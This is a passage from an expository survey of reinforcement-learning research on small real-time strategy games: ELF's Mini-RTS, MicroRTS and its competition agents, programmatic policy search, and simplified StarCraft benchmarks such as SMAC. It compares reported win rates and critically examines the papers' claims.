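The tech tree is one step deep. A player builds a barracks and then chooses between two kinds of tank. The match ends when one side destroys the other's base, usually after 1,000 to 6,000 ticks.

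Units in Mini-RTS have exact positions instead of standing on grid cells. They take up space and can't pass through one another, and the engine plans their paths. The map has fog of war, and moving and attacking take time. At each tick, both players can send commands, and the engine carries them out and updates the game state.

The engine has no randomness, so the same orders from the same start always produce the same match. To give the agent more varied experience, the researchers placed bases and minerals at random and added random units and buildings at the start of training matches. When they played an AI against itself, each side won about half the matches, so neither side had an advantage.

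### A thousand games and one network

A graphics processor works efficiently only when it handles many observations together, but a single game supplies one at a time. ELF gets round this by running many games side by side. In the sample program that Tian and colleagues give, it works like this:

1. ELF starts 1,024 games, each in its own thread of C++, a fast programming language.
2. A game that needs a decision stops and waits. Once 256 games are waiting, ELF gathers their observations into one batch.
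3. The network processes the batch, and the program samples an action for each game.
4. Those 256 games continue. The other 768 did not have to stop while the network was working.

The part of the program that updates the network also receives batches, but these contain several steps of each game, with the actions and rewards.

Most research platforms at the time wrapped each game separately in Python, the language researchers use to write their networks. Python lets only one thread execute its code at a time, so running many games this way makes poor use of a processor with many cores. ELF keeps the games in C++ and uses Python only for the learning.

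Mini-RTS runs at about 40,000 ticks per second on one core of a laptop, and at 165,000 on four. An average match lasts 4,000 ticks, so it takes a tenth of a second on one core. Tian reports that 10,000 test matches took a minute and a half, or about 110 matches per second.

These figures are in ticks per second. At 40,000 ticks per second on each core, an agent that decides every 50 ticks makes 800 decisions per second. Tian and colleagues compare their 40,000 with 6,000 frames per second for Atari games and 2,000 for StarCraft through TorchCraft, but Mini-RTS draws no graphics and has far less to simulate than StarCraft. *Game AI Research with Fast Planet Wars Variants* (2018) reports about 50,000 ticks per second on one thread for both ELF and MicroRTS, and more than ten times that for its own game. These speeds depend on how much happens in each tick as well as on how efficient the code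 is.

A faster simulator also reduces only the training time spent waiting for simulation. With 16 cores, ELF ran an Atari game about three times as fast per core as OpenAI Gym, the standard platform. Yet Facebook's *Introducing ELF* reports that training on Atari games was only about 30% faster. The two measurements may come from different set-ups, but a gap like this would be expected if the network's computations take up much of the training time.

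### From one command to every tick

The engine has a built-in hierarchy of commands. Suppose a player owns three tanks and chooses ATTACK at tick 2,000:

- ATTACK is a *strategic* command, which can affect all the player's units. In the same tick, it issues a command to each tank to attack the enemy base.
- Each tank's command is *durative*, so it stays in force until the tank has achieved its goal. If the base is out of range, it can issue another durative command, such as a move.
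- At every tick, the durative command issues an *immediate* one, which changes the game at once. It might move the tank a short distance or damage the target.

If the player makes another choice at tick 2,050, the three tanks will have carried out about 150 immediate commands from one earlier decision.

Researchers can connect an agent at any of these levels and leave the levels below to scripts. Tian and colleagues connected theirs at the top, where it chose among nine commands:

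| Command | What the script does |
|---|---|
| IDLE | Nothing |
| BUILD_WORKER | Trains a worker if the base is free |
| BUILD_BARRACK | Picks a worker, sends it to an empty place and builds a barracks |
| BUILD_MELEE_ATTACKER | Trains a melee attacker if a barracks is free |
| BUILD_RANGE_ATTACKER | Trains a range attacker if a barracks is free |
| ATTACK | Sends all tanks against the enemy base |
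| ATTACK_IN_RANGE | Has all tanks attack the enemies in sight |
| HIT_AND_RUN | Sends range attackers to shoot near the enemy base and back away if the enemy strikes back |
| ALL_DEFEND | Has all tanks attack enemies near the player's base and minerals |

If the player doesn't have the resources for a building or unit, the engine cancels the command, so the agent loses a turn but does nothing illegal. The agent has the same nine choices however large its army is. Tian explains that the team cut the joint actions to these nine so that existing learning methods would work.

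### What the agent received

The network's input is a 20 by 20 grid. The program rounds each unit's position to a cell and records the unit's type and health there. It adds the player's stock of minerals as a separate layer. The grid includes only what the player's own units can see, except for the enemy base, whose location is always included so that the agent can attack it.

The network is a simple convolutional network that outputs probabilities for the nine commands and an estimate of the position's value. It receives only the current grid and has no recurrent memory, so if an enemy tank goes back into the fog, the network has no record that the tank exists.

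The agent makes a decision every 50 ticks, or about 80 in an average match. Its only reward comes at the end, +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, so there is still a delay between investment and result, but it spans far fewer decisions than the thousands in a StarCraft match.

Mini-RTS came with two scripted opponents, SIMPLE and HIT_N_RUN, which both build three workers and a barracks. SIMPLE then trains five melee attackers and sends them all to attack. HIT_N_RUN trains ranged attackers and begins to harass the enemy base as soon as it has two. Both scripts can see the whole map.

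### Win rates against two scripts

Tian and colleagues trained the agent with A3C, an actor-critic method that learns from many games in parallel. They repeated each experiment five times and tested the trained agents over 10,000 matches. The table gives average win rates in percent. Every player except the human made a decision every 50 ticks.

| Player | Against SIMPLE | Against HIT_N_RUN |
|---|---|---|
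| Random commands | 24.2 | 25.9 |
| Agent trained against SIMPLE | 68.4 | 26.6 |
| Agent trained against HIT_N_RUN | 34.6 | 63.6 |
| Agent trained against both | 51.8 | 54.7 |
| Tree search with full information | 73.2 | 62.7 |
| One human player, 20 games | 90 | 50 |

The paper's abstract reports wins "more than 70% of the time". This matches the median of the five runs against SIMPLE (72.2%) but not the mean (68.4%). The median against HIT_N_RUN was 65.5%.

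Random commands win about a quarter of matches, because the scripts that carry them out already handle gathering, building and fighting. An agent's learning is therefore measured by how far its win rate exceeds that baseline. The agent trained against SIMPLE did much better than random play against SIMPLE, but its 26.6% win rate against HIT_N_RUN was no better than random. The agent trained against HIT_N_RUN did slightly better than random play against SIMPLE, but its results varied widely across five runs.

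Training against both scripts produced a more even agent, which won 53.2% of matches against an equal mixture of the two, compared with 47.5% and 49.1% for the specialists. Tian and colleagues conclude that agents need varied opponents to be hard to exploit. The specialists' results support the warning about training on one opponent, but they don't show that two are enough, because nobody tested the agent trained on both against a third.

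The human result is imprecise because a win rate of 50% over 20 games has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The person was probably better than the agent against SIMPLE, which Tian and colleagues found vulnerable to hit-and-run attacks. The agent could order such an attack with a single command but still lost almost a third of its matches against SIMPLE.

The tree search was not trained. It had access to the full state, including what the fog hid, and could simulate the rules exactly. For each decision, eight threads each played 100 random continuations to the end of the match, and the program chose the command that the search had visited most often. Each decision took two to three seconds, compared with at most a millisecond for the trained network, so a match of 80 decisions took more than three minutes.

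Search and the network had similar win rates, although only the network had to deal with the fog. This comparison can't establish whether the fog did much harm, because 800 random continuations may have been too few for search to make good use of the extra information. Tian and colleagues also warn against comparing the two methods directly.

### What helped the agent learn

Changes to the network's design made the clearest difference. The researchers added *batch normalisation*, which keeps the signals inside the network on a similar scale, and *Leaky ReLU*, which lets through a small part of each negative signal instead of setting it to zero. Leaky ReLU matters because most cells of the input grid are empty. Together, the two changes raised the mean win rate from 54.7% to 68.4% against SIMPLE and from 57.0% to 63.6% against HIT_N_RUN. With five runs per setting, only the first gain is much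 larger than the variation between runs.

Longer returns also gave better results in Mini-RTS, even after the researchers accounted for the extra experience that each one uses. A3C agents for Atari games had used returns of 5 decisions. For their other Mini-RTS experiments, the researchers used 6 decisions, which cover 300 ticks, and the value function estimated the outcome of the rest of the match.

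In the curriculum, the built-in AI played the first $k$ ticks for the agent, with $k$ drawn at random between 0 and 1,000, and then the agent took over. This gave the agent a working economy and a variety of starting positions. The built-in AI played less of the opening as training went on, until the agent played whole matches alone, as it did in every test.

| Training | Against SIMPLE | Against HIT_N_RUN | Agent trained on both scripts, against the mixture |
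|---|---|---|---|
| Without the curriculum | 66.0 | 54.4 | 47.7 |
| With the curriculum | 68.4 | 63.6 | 53.2 |

Tian and colleagues say the curriculum plays an important role. All three differences are in the curriculum's favor, but each is only about one standard error because results varied widely between runs of the same experiment. Five runs are too few to tell whether the curriculum helped in Mini-RTS.

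### An opponent that reacted only every 50 ticks

The researchers watched the agent play and found that it had learned to exploit a gap in its opponent's timing. It sent two tanks to the enemy base. The defenders destroyed one, then did not attack the other until the next tick divisible by 50.

This happens because the opponent's script, too, chooses a command only at ticks 0, 50, 100 and so on. If the defenders destroy the first tank at tick 2,012, they have finished their order and won't get another until tick 2,050. The second tank can shoot at the base for those 38 ticks without anyone shooting back. If tanks die at random moments, the average gap is about 25 ticks.

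The ATTACK command sends every tank, so the agent cannot pick out two to send. It must therefore have learned to attack when it had exactly two. This is sensible against this opponent but would be a poor plan against one that immediately fired on the second tank.

The researchers also varied how often the opponent could act, while the agent continued to decide every 50 ticks:

| Ticks between the opponent's decisions | Win rate against SIMPLE | Win rate against HIT_N_RUN |
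|---|---|---|
| 50 | 68.4 | 63.6 |
| 20 | 61.4 | 55.4 |
| 10 | 52.8 | 51.1 |

The scripts followed the same plans in every row, and letting them react sooner was enough to reduce the agent's clear lead to roughly even matches. Some of the drop must come from closing the gap that the agent exploited, and some from quicker opponents defending better in general, but the figures don't separate the two. Tian and colleagues add that agents could learn different strategies for faster opponents, so they were capable of more than the trick with two tanks.

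Timing had the opposite effect in Capture the Flag, another game on the same engine. The agent won about 60% of matches when it made a decision every 10 ticks and its opponent made one every 50, but it did badly when both used the same interval.

A win rate against a script thus applies only to that script at a particular speed. Changing the speed shifted the win rate against SIMPLE by about 16 percentage points, so "beats the built-in AI 70% of the time" is incomplete without that setting. A reader also needs to know how often random play wins, what information each side had, and whether the agent trained against the same opponent. Here the opponent could see the whole map and the agent couldn't, so the conditions did not all favour the agent.

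### How much of StarCraft is left?

Tian and colleagues write that Mini-RTS "captures all the basic dynamics of StarCraft", and they list fog, gathering, building, attack and defence. Most of these are in the engine. The agent had to learn a smaller part:

| Part of the game | What the engine simulates | What the agent had to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Mining, costs, construction and training | When to buy a worker, a barracks or a tank |
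| Commanding many units | Separate movement, collisions and combat for each unit | Which command to give to the whole army |
| Fog of war | Hidden units and buildings | How to play without seeing every enemy, but with the enemy base's location given |
| Delayed reward | Matches of about 4,000 ticks | How to connect some 80 decisions with one result |
| Opponent | Any program or person | How to beat one or two fixed scripts |

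The fog matters much less here than in StarCraft. None of the nine commands is for scouting, so the agent sees new ground mainly when its tanks attack or defend. It doesn't need to search for the enemy base, and it can't remember the army it saw there a minute earlier.

Mini-RTS also reduces time pressure, because the game pauses while the network computes. Even the tree search could take three seconds over a decision, far longer than a StarCraft frame lasts. The agent can still react late because it decides only once every 50 ticks, but slow computation adds no further delay.

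In one of the researchers' pictures of "interesting behaviors", a range attacker distracts the defenders while a melee attacker goes for the base. In another, the agent's tanks attack one enemy at a time. The agent cannot give an order to a single tank, so these manoeuvres come from both the agent's timing of its global commands and the scripts that carry them out.

Leaving aside the tech tree, the claim is fair for the engine, but it overstates the problem the agent solved. The agent still had to learn from wins and losses alone when to invest and when to fight, over whole matches with part of the map hidden. Hu and colleagues credit this experiment with showing that an agent can learn a full small game through predefined macro-actions. TStarBot1 then applied this approach to StarCraft II with far more computing power.

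### What became of the platform

The NIPS 2017 conference accepted the paper and published the reviews. One reviewer doubted that RTS games would become "the next Atari or Go" and saw the paper's contribution as software. This reviewer also noted that a faster simulator helps only if the simulator was the bottleneck. Another thought the platform would greatly help research but wanted to see the curriculum tried on more complex games.

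Facebook soon turned to Go with a new version of ELF that included OpenGo, a reimplementation of DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero programs. On its *ELF* page, Meta advertises training across thousands of machines. Plaat's textbook lists ELF mainly among programs for learning board games. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the new version's code last changed in June 2019.

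Facebook Research archived the original code on 31 October 2023, which made it read-only. By then, users had reported that it failed with newer versions of Python and of PyTorch, the library used to train the networks, so repeating the 2017 experiments today would take some repair work. One user had also complained in 2018 that they could find no precise description of the Mini-RTS game state, and that complaint was still open when the code was archived.

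Outside Facebook, Qin, Pang and Yu (2019), in *Improving Fictitious Play Reinforcement Learning with Expanding Models*, used Mini-RTS to study how an agent can learn to beat new opponents without forgetting how to beat old ones. Their remedy gives the agent several networks:

1. The agent trains a new network against a pool of past opponents and leaves its older networks unchanged.
2. A selector network learns which of them should act in each situation, so the agent can switch between them during a match.
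3. A new opponent trains to beat this combined agent and then joins the pool.

Qin and colleagues report that the method reduced forgetting and made learning more efficient in Mini-RTS and two simpler games. The method's opponents also adapt to the agent, unlike SIMPLE and HIT_N_RUN.

Hu and colleagues' agents follow written instructions in a newer game, also called Mini-RTS, built on the original's engine. It has six types of building and seven types of army unit, most of which counter one another as in rock-paper-scissors. Maps are random grids of 32 by 32 cells with water that only dragons can cross. One building, the workshop, can produce three different units, so an enemy who sees it can't be sure which to expect. The agent chooses an order for every unit, so it again has to control many units at once, a problem the original game's nine global commands had removed.

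Later papers that mention MiniRTS often mean this version. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (2021) uses it with its recorded human matches. *Semantically Aligned Task Decomposition in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) divides the player's units between two agents and has a language model set their tasks. The paper starts from the policy that Xu, Wang and Wu trained in 2022 and describes that policy as the best available for the game.

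*AI and Wargaming* (2020), a survey of tools for military simulation, judged the ELF platform reasonably fast and well designed but saw no particular advantage in using it for wargames. It described Mini-RTS as similar to MicroRTS. In 2021, Huang and colleagues listed Mini-RTS among the faster alternatives to StarCraft, but they built Gym-μRTS, which has a full set of unit orders, on MicroRTS.

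## What has MicroRTS shown about learning the whole game on a small budget?

In MicroRTS, the player directs every step of each unit's work, while Mini-RTS leaves those steps to scripts. MicroRTS has plain graphics and few rules, so one machine can train an agent on whole matches with the full set of unit orders.

### The rules and the observation

A match takes place on a grid, and each unit, building or resource deposit fills one cell. Moraes and Lelis (2024) describe two kinds of building in *Searching for Programmatic Policies in Semantic Spaces*. A base stores resources and trains workers, and a barracks trains light, heavy and ranged soldiers. Workers harvest, build and fight. Heavy soldiers counter light ones, light soldiers counter ranged ones, and ranged soldiers counter heavy ones. A player wins by eliminating everything the opponent owns.

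Fog of war and random outcomes are optional. Huang and colleagues left both out when they trained the first strong agents in Gym-μRTS.

Gym-μRTS describes each cell with 27 values in five groups. In each group, one value is 1 and the rest are 0. This is the code for an idle worker that belongs to player 1, has one hit point and carries nothing:

| Feature | Possible values, in order | Code |
|---|---|---|
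| Hit points | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or more | 0 1 0 0 0 |
| Resources | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or more | 1 0 0 0 0 |
| Owner | player 1, nobody, player 2 | 1 0 0 |
| Type | nothing, resource, base, barracks, worker, light, heavy, ranged | 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 |
| Current action | none, move, harvest, return, produce, attack | 1 0 0 0 0 0 |

If the worker picked up one resource and started walking, the second row would change to 0 1 0 0 0 and the last to 0 1 0 0 0 0.

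Each of the 27 values forms a *feature plane*, a layer as large as the map. A 16 by 16 map therefore gives the network $16 \times 16 \times 27 = 6{,}912$ values. Because the counts stop at four, the network receives the same input whether its base has 4 resources saved or 20.

Researchers still use this encoding, for example in *CausalXRL* (2026). The maintained version of the interface, the Farama Foundation's *MicroRTS-Py*, adds two planes that mark walls. When fog is on, it adds two more that show the agent whether the opponent can see each unit.

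### Sixty-three hours on one GPU

Huang and colleagues trained their agents with PPO on a single 16 by 16 map, always starting from the top left corner. Each agent played 24 games in parallel, for 300 million steps in total. In the version that commands units one at a time, the program collected 256 steps from each game, then updated the network on all 6,144, and did this almost 49,000 times. The best agent took 63 hours to train on a machine with one GPU, three virtual processor cores and 16 GB of memory, or about 1,300 steps per second.

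This agent won 91% of its matches against 13 bots, playing 100 matches against each. Eleven of the bots came from past competitions, and the other two were a random player and a passive one. If the agent always beat those two, it won about 89% of its matches against the rest. It had trained against four of the 13 bots. Huang and colleagues tested only the best of the four runs of each set-up, so a typical run would probably have scored lower.

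Masking illegal orders made the largest difference. The agent won 0% of its test matches without masks and 82% with full masks, according to the summary in *A Competition Winning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent in microRTS* (Goodfriend, 2024). Masking only the type of order still leaves many illegal choices. For example, a soldier with one enemy in range may legally attack, but only one of the 49 cells it could target contains that enemy. Huang and colleagues suggest that StarCraft II agents, whose interface masks only the type of command, might also benefit from full masks.

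The choice of training opponents mattered too. The first agents trained only against CoacAI, the script that won the 2020 competition, and they often lost to WorkerRush, a much simpler script that attacks with workers. Huang and colleagues then used CoacAI as the opponent in 18 of the 24 games, and WorkerRush, LightRush and a bot that moves mostly at random in two each. This clearly helped the agents that use GridNet, which outputs an order for every cell at once, but it helped the agents that command units one at a time less.

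Most of the remaining improvement came from changing the network's architecture. Residual blocks, which add their input back to their output, worked well for agents that command units one at a time. GridNet did better with an encoder-decoder, which shrinks the map and then enlarges it again. Networks with more parameters were not reliably better. The best agent that commands units one at a time won 91% of its games and the best GridNet agent won 89%, too close to say which method is stronger.

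Droplet, the bot that usually won by destroying the agent's first barracks, uses tree search to improve a worker rush. Other bots rarely destroyed the barracks, so the agent had little practice recovering from that loss. Training against Droplet might have helped, but bots that search before every move slow training considerably.

The agent learned without recorded matches to imitate, but it relied on hand-set rewards, bots that other people had written, and masks taken from the game's rules.

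### A competition that scripts usually won

Those bots came from a competition that started in 2017. In *The First MicroRTS Artificial Intelligence Competition*, Ontañón, Barriga and colleagues (2018) explain that they wanted entrants to work on research problems instead of the engineering that a StarCraft bot requires. Every agent plays every other agent on a set of maps and has 100 milliseconds to choose its orders at each tick. Agents also get a *forward model*, a simulator in which they can try out plans before acting.

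The forward model makes search possible, but 100 milliseconds allows few simulations. At the speeds Ontañón measured on small maps, his naive sampling method could run roughly 160 to 370 in that time. NaiveMCTS, a tree search based on this method, came ninth in the 2020 competition, behind the scripts LightRush and WorkerRush. A search-based bot, Tiamat, won in 2018, but scripts won in 2017, 2020 and 2021. The 2021 winner, Mayari, was hand-coded in Java.

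Earlier competitions also had one track with fog and another with random outcomes. Richoux, whose bots competed in the fog track, thought these conditions would push entrants beyond simple but efficient scripts. The organisers dropped both tracks for 2025 because they attracted too little interest.

### How RAISocketAI won in 2023

RAISocketAI, by Scott Goodfriend, was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to win the MicroRTS competition. It contains seven networks, only one of which plays on any given map. Training them took 70 GPU-days, about 27 times as long as training the best Gym-μRTS agent.

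Goodfriend first trained a general network on the five smallest of the eight maps the organisers had published in advance. Training used PPO and GridNet, and the network played against itself and its earlier versions. Goodfriend fixed a self-play bug in the original Gym-μRTS software, which marked neutral resources as the opponent's when the agent played second.

The network learned from three rewards: a shaped reward for useful steps, a reward for the difference in value between the two sides' units, and a reward based on whether the agent won or lost. Each reward had its own value function, which estimated the return from it. Training relied mostly on the first two rewards at the start, because they gave frequent feedback, and gradually shifted to the third, because winning was the actual goal.

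After self-play, the network won 91% of its matches against the bots that Huang and colleagues had used, but only 20% against CoacAI. Goodfriend then trained it further in three rounds:

1. Half of the training games were against CoacAI.
2. Half were against CoacAI or Mayari, in equal shares, and the reward came mainly from wins and losses.
3. The opponents stayed the same, but the network had better masks and a small change in its design.

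It then won 98% of its matches overall and about 90% against each of the two former champions. Self-play had not prepared it for CoacAI.

The general network still did badly on some of the other maps. On a 32 by 32 map with distant resources, it won less than 10% of its matches. Goodfriend copied the trained network and continued training each copy on a single map. This took much less time than training from scratch, because the network already moved its units sensibly and its value functions gave reasonable estimates. The copies won over 90% of their matches on the maps they were trained on.

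The table gives win rates in percent. In the benchmark, which had no strict time limit, RAISocketAI played WorkerRush, LightRush, CoacAI and Mayari. In the competition, it played 16 other agents.

| Map | Benchmark, all four bots | Benchmark, Mayari only | Competition, all opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| basesWorkers, 8×8 | 99 | 100 | 66 |
| FourBasesWorkers, 8×8 | 100 | 98 | 95 |
| NoWhereToRun, 9×8 | 98 | 99 | 84 |
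| basesWorkers, 16×16 | 97 | 98 | 100 |
| TwoBasesBarracks, 16×16 | 97 | 100 | 75 |
| DoubleGame, 24×24 | 98 | 100 | 80 |
| BWDistantResources, 32×32 | 94 | 99 | 54 |
| BloodBath, 64×64 | 25 | 0 | 34 |

RAISocketAI won 72% of its competition games, the most of any agent eligible for the title. Two agents that the organisers had added for comparison scored higher overall, Mayari with 82% and 2L with 76%. RAISocketAI won 65% of its games against Mayari and 60% against 2L, but it lost to weaker opponents more often than either of them did.

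Slow computers probably caused some of these losses. On the first map in the table, RAISocketAI won nearly every game in three of the organisers' five batches and lost nearly every game in the other two. A change in the quality of play is unlikely to explain this pattern, but running those two batches on a machine too slow for the network to meet the time limit would.

The title also depended only on the eight published maps. This favoured an agent with networks trained for particular maps, so the win is better evidence of what reinforcement learning can do on known maps than on new ones.

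### Why the largest map was so hard

A larger map takes longer to process. GridNet produces orders for 256 cells on a 16 by 16 map and 4,096 cells on a 64 by 64 map, and the competition machines had to do this in 100 milliseconds without a GPU. For large maps, Goodfriend saved computation by using a network that shrinks the map more.

On the 32 by 32 map, where both designs had a specially trained version, the smaller design won 61% of its benchmark games and the larger one won 94%. Against CoacAI, they won 23% and 88%. The smaller design had also trained for fewer steps, so speed explains only part of the gap.

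Matches on large maps also last longer. A later version of Goodfriend's agent averaged 3,500 steps per game on the 64 by 64 map and about 925 on the 32 by 32 one, so on the larger map it had to learn how early decisions affected a result nearly four times as many steps away.

The best strategy also changes with map size. Opposite corners are 14 moves apart on an 8 by 8 grid and 126 apart on a 64 by 64 grid. If a move takes 10 ticks, a rush between the corners arrives after 140 ticks on the small map and 1,260 on the large one. On the large map, a player who spent resources on workers and barracks may have recovered those resources before the rush arrives. Goodfriend found that sending soldiers and spare workers forward immediately was strong on every published map except the largest, where building up an army first seemed to work better, though his agents struggled to learn to do so.

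In a follow-up experiment, Goodfriend tested whether imitation could solve the problem. A new network for each range of map sizes first learned to copy Mayari's moves in matches between bots, then trained with PPO using only wins and losses as rewards. The networks' overall win rate rose from 71% after imitation to 88% after PPO. The final rate matched RAISocketAI's benchmark result without hand-written rewards or networks for single maps, but training took about as much computation.

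On the 64 by 64 map, PPO made play worse against the strongest bots:

| Opponent on the 64×64 map | After imitation | After PPO |
|---|---|---|
| LightRush | 63 | 88 |
| CoacAI | 20 | 0 |
| Mayari | 40 | 5 |

The agent now started with a reasonable strategy and sometimes won, so it had rewards to learn from. But its win rate in training games fell from 40–50% to 20% before recovering. The network averaged 55 milliseconds per turn and timed out in only 11% of games on this map, so speed was not the main problem either. Goodfriend suspected that the training settings needed more tuning and suggested letting existing bots play the opening, as in the Mini-RTS curriculum. This one map took up more than two thirds of the experiment's training time.

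### Strategies written as programs

The comparison agent 2L came from a different approach, which searches for a short, readable program instead of adjusting the numbers in a network. The programs use a small language made for MicroRTS, with ready-made actions such as harvesting. This invented example shows the idea in simplified form:

```
for each unit:
    if it is a worker, harvest
    if it is a barracks, train a ranged soldier
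    attack the nearest enemy
```

Once a unit has an order, later lines can't change it, so the workers harvest and only the soldiers attack. If the last line moves to the top, the workers attack too and no unit gathers resources, which turns the economic strategy into a worker rush.

The search uses such edits. In the method that Moraes and Lelis tested, it works as follows:

1. The search starts with a random program.
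2. It makes 1,000 variants, each with one part of the program replaced.
3. It plays matches with the variants and keeps the best one.
4. It repeats this until no variant is better, then starts again from another random program.

The search uses a form of self-play. After at most 400 seconds, the best program found becomes available as an opponent, and the goal is then to find a program that beats it.

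Many edits to a program have no effect, such as adding an order under a condition that is never true. In the ordinary search, about 19% of variants behaved exactly like the original. Moraes and Lelis reduced this to 1% with a method called LISS. It collects program parts from an earlier search and tries them in 400 game positions. If two parts give the same orders in every position, it keeps only one. Most new variants then use parts from this library.

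They ran LISS separately on six maps and played the resulting programs against three competition winners. The table gives LISS's score out of 100, with a draw counting as half a win:

| Map | Against CoacAI | Against Mayari | Against RAISocketAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoWhereToRun, 9×8 | 55.0 | 57.5 | 40.8 |
| itsNotSafe, 15×14 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 100.0 |
| letMeOut, 16×8 | 72.5 | 88.3 | 60.0 |
| Barricades, 24×24 | 45.0 | 65.0 | 97.5 |
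| Chambers, 32×32 | 37.5 | 47.5 | 100.0 |
| BloodBath, 64×64 | 67.5 | 90.0 | 100.0 |

RAISocketAI had trained on only the first and last of these maps, so those two give the fairest comparison. It came out ahead on the small map and lost every game on the large one. Each score comes from about 50 matches, so 40.8 is not clearly different from an even result, but the defeat on the large map is clear.

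Moraes and Lelis attribute the result on the small map to unit control. A network can learn precise manoeuvres in combat, while their language mainly expresses larger choices, such as which soldiers to train. On a large map, the program has an advantage because its loop works for any number of units and its ready-made actions replace thousands of separate moves.

But LISS's scores against the two hand-written bots did not rise steadily with map size, and it lost to both on the 32 by 32 map. So its perfect record against RAISocketAI on the largest map was probably due in large part to RAISocketAI's weakness there, which Goodfriend's own benchmark had already shown.

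*InnateCoder* (Moraes, Sadmine and colleagues, 2025) begins the search with help from a language model. The model receives a description of the game and the grammar of the programming language, and writes a set of complete strategies. These rarely play well as a whole, so InnateCoder cuts them into parts, removes parts that behave alike and uses the rest as building blocks. For example, "if the enemy is near, attack and train a soldier" also yields "attack", "train a soldier" and "attack and train a soldier". InnateCoder uses the language model only before the search begins, so playing a match takes no more computation than running an ordinary program.

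Moraes and colleagues report that InnateCoder, using one CPU, beat a PPO agent in over 70% of matches. That is strong play for very little hardware, but InnateCoder started with an advantage because its programming language already contains skills such as harvesting, which a PPO agent in Gym-μRTS has to assemble from single moves.

### The competition since 2023

According to Leenders and colleagues, TMA was the top entrant in 2024, both on the published maps and on all maps together. But RAISocketAI was the hardest to beat of the twelve bots in their 2026 comparison.

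The microRTS AI competition's *General Rules* for 2025 list ten published maps, all 16 by 16. The organisers also use hidden maps to discourage strategies written for particular maps, but those results don't count towards the ranking. An agent has an hour to prepare the first time it plays a map, enough for nine of LISS's 400-second searches. A new informal track allows more computation per move, which removes one obstacle RAISocketAI faced.

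The 2026 MicroRTS LLM Competition, for agents that use language models, uses maps of 8 by 8 and 16 by 16. Its six reference opponents include WorkerRush, LightRush, Tiamat and CoacAI. The published maps in both contests are therefore no larger than those on which RAISocketAI won at least 97% of its benchmark matches, and neither contest ranks agents on the 64 by 64 map where RAISocketAI lost.

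## Which difficulties survive when the game is made small?

MicroRTS and Mini-RTS let one machine play whole matches, but each leaves out different parts of StarCraft. Researchers have cut the cost of RTS games in three main ways:

- Play only part of the game on its original engine. Vinyals and colleagues released seven *mini-games* with the StarCraft II Learning Environment, each a short task such as collecting minerals. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), known as SMAC, keeps only the battles. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, made those battles less predictable, and Panda, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Bridge*, added a larger map and a second goal.
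- Keep the whole match but leave the lower levels to scripts, as TStarBot1 did with its macro-actions in StarCraft II.
- Write a simpler and faster game. MicroRTS and Mini-RTS do this, and Mini-RTS also scripts the lower levels. Andersen, Goodwin and Granmo (2018), in *Deep RTS*, describe another such game, and the Lux AI Challenge, a programming contest, has a new one each season. Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues (2023), in *JaxMARL*, present SMAX, which imitates SMAC's battles on a graphics processor.

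The fog column in this table describes published results, because several of these games can run with or without fog.

| Environment | Fog | Economy | Units commanded | What the agent learns | Opponent | Speed and hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II mini-games | In the search task | In 2 of 7 tasks | 1 to 9 soldiers at the start, or a small base | One task at a time | None, or scripted enemies | 1,600–2,000 ticks/s on a simple map, one CPU thread |
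| SMAC | Limited sight | No | 2 to 27 | Unit control | Scripted | 27–83 steps/s, CPU |
| SMACv2 | Limited sight | No | 5 to 20 | Unit control | Scripted | Same engine as SMAC |
| SMAX | Limited sight | No | 3 to 27 | Unit control | Scripted | Up to 2.7 million steps/s, one A100 GPU |
| Deep RTS | Optional | Yes | Workers and army, by selecting units | Economy and combat | Random player | Over 6 million steps/s, one desktop |
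| Lux AI, Season 2 | No | Yes | Fleets of changing size | All levels | Other entrants, or self-play | 136,000–363,000 steps/s, one A100 GPU |
| Two-Bridge | No | No | 5 | Unit control and choice of goal | Scripted | About 10 steps/s in trial training runs, one GPU |
| Mini-RTS | Yes, but the enemy base is always visible | Yes | Whole army at once | Strategy | Two scripts | 40,000 ticks/s per core; 6 CPUs and 1 GPU |
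| MicroRTS | Usually off | Yes | All | All levels | Scripts and search bots | 1,300 steps/s in training; 1 GPU and 3 CPU cores |

These speeds are not directly comparable. A step is one tick in some games, eight ticks in SMAC and a whole turn in Lux AI, and the figures for Two-Bridge and MicroRTS include learning time.

Andersen and colleagues call MicroRTS overly simplistic, but Huang and Ontañón say it keeps the essential difficulties: simultaneous and durative actions, a large branching factor and real-time decisions. They don't list fog of war, and the strongest MicroRTS agents played without it.

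### One skill at a time

In the mini-games, the agent uses the full game's screen-and-mouse interface but earns a reward for one task. Vinyals and colleagues trained three network designs on each task, with 100 runs per design. The table shows average scores. Random search tests many untrained networks and keeps the best one.

| Task | Random orders | Random search | Best trained agent | Human grandmaster |
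|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move to a beacon | 1 | 25 | 26 | 28 |
| Collect mineral shards | 17 | 32 | 104 | 177 |
| Find and defeat Zerglings | 4 | 21 | 49 | 61 |
| Defeat Roaches | 1 | 51 | 101 | 215 |
| Defeat Zerglings and Banelings | 23 | 55 | 96 | 727 |
| Collect minerals and gas | 12 | 2,318 | 3,978 | 7,566 |
| Build Marines | below 1 | 8 | 6 | 133 |

Vinyals and colleagues consider Build Marines the closest of these tasks to the full game. The agent has to train workers, gather minerals, build supply depots and barracks, and then train soldiers. There is no enemy, and the agent can use only the commands the task requires. Even so, the best trained agent did no better than random search and scored less than 5% of the grandmaster's score. In Collect minerals and gas, only the best convolutional agent learned to train more workers. Learning to invest was therefore hard even in a short task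 without fog or an opponent.

A year later, agents in *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) set the best scores in six of the seven tasks and beat the grandmaster in four. But a separate agent learned each task, so none had to decide when to gather, build or fight.

### Battles that agents could win by the clock

SMAC has 14 battles in which each soldier is a separate agent. A soldier sees only what is within a circle around itself, with a default radius of 9 according to *Multi-Agent Policy Transfer via Task Relationship Modeling* (2022). By 2022, several methods won most of the 14 battles nearly every time. Ellis and colleagues tested how much the soldiers needed to see.

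If a battle always starts the same way and nothing in it depends on chance, a team can win by replaying a fixed list of orders. Soldier $i$'s order then depends only on the time step $t$:

$$a^i_t = f_i(t)$$

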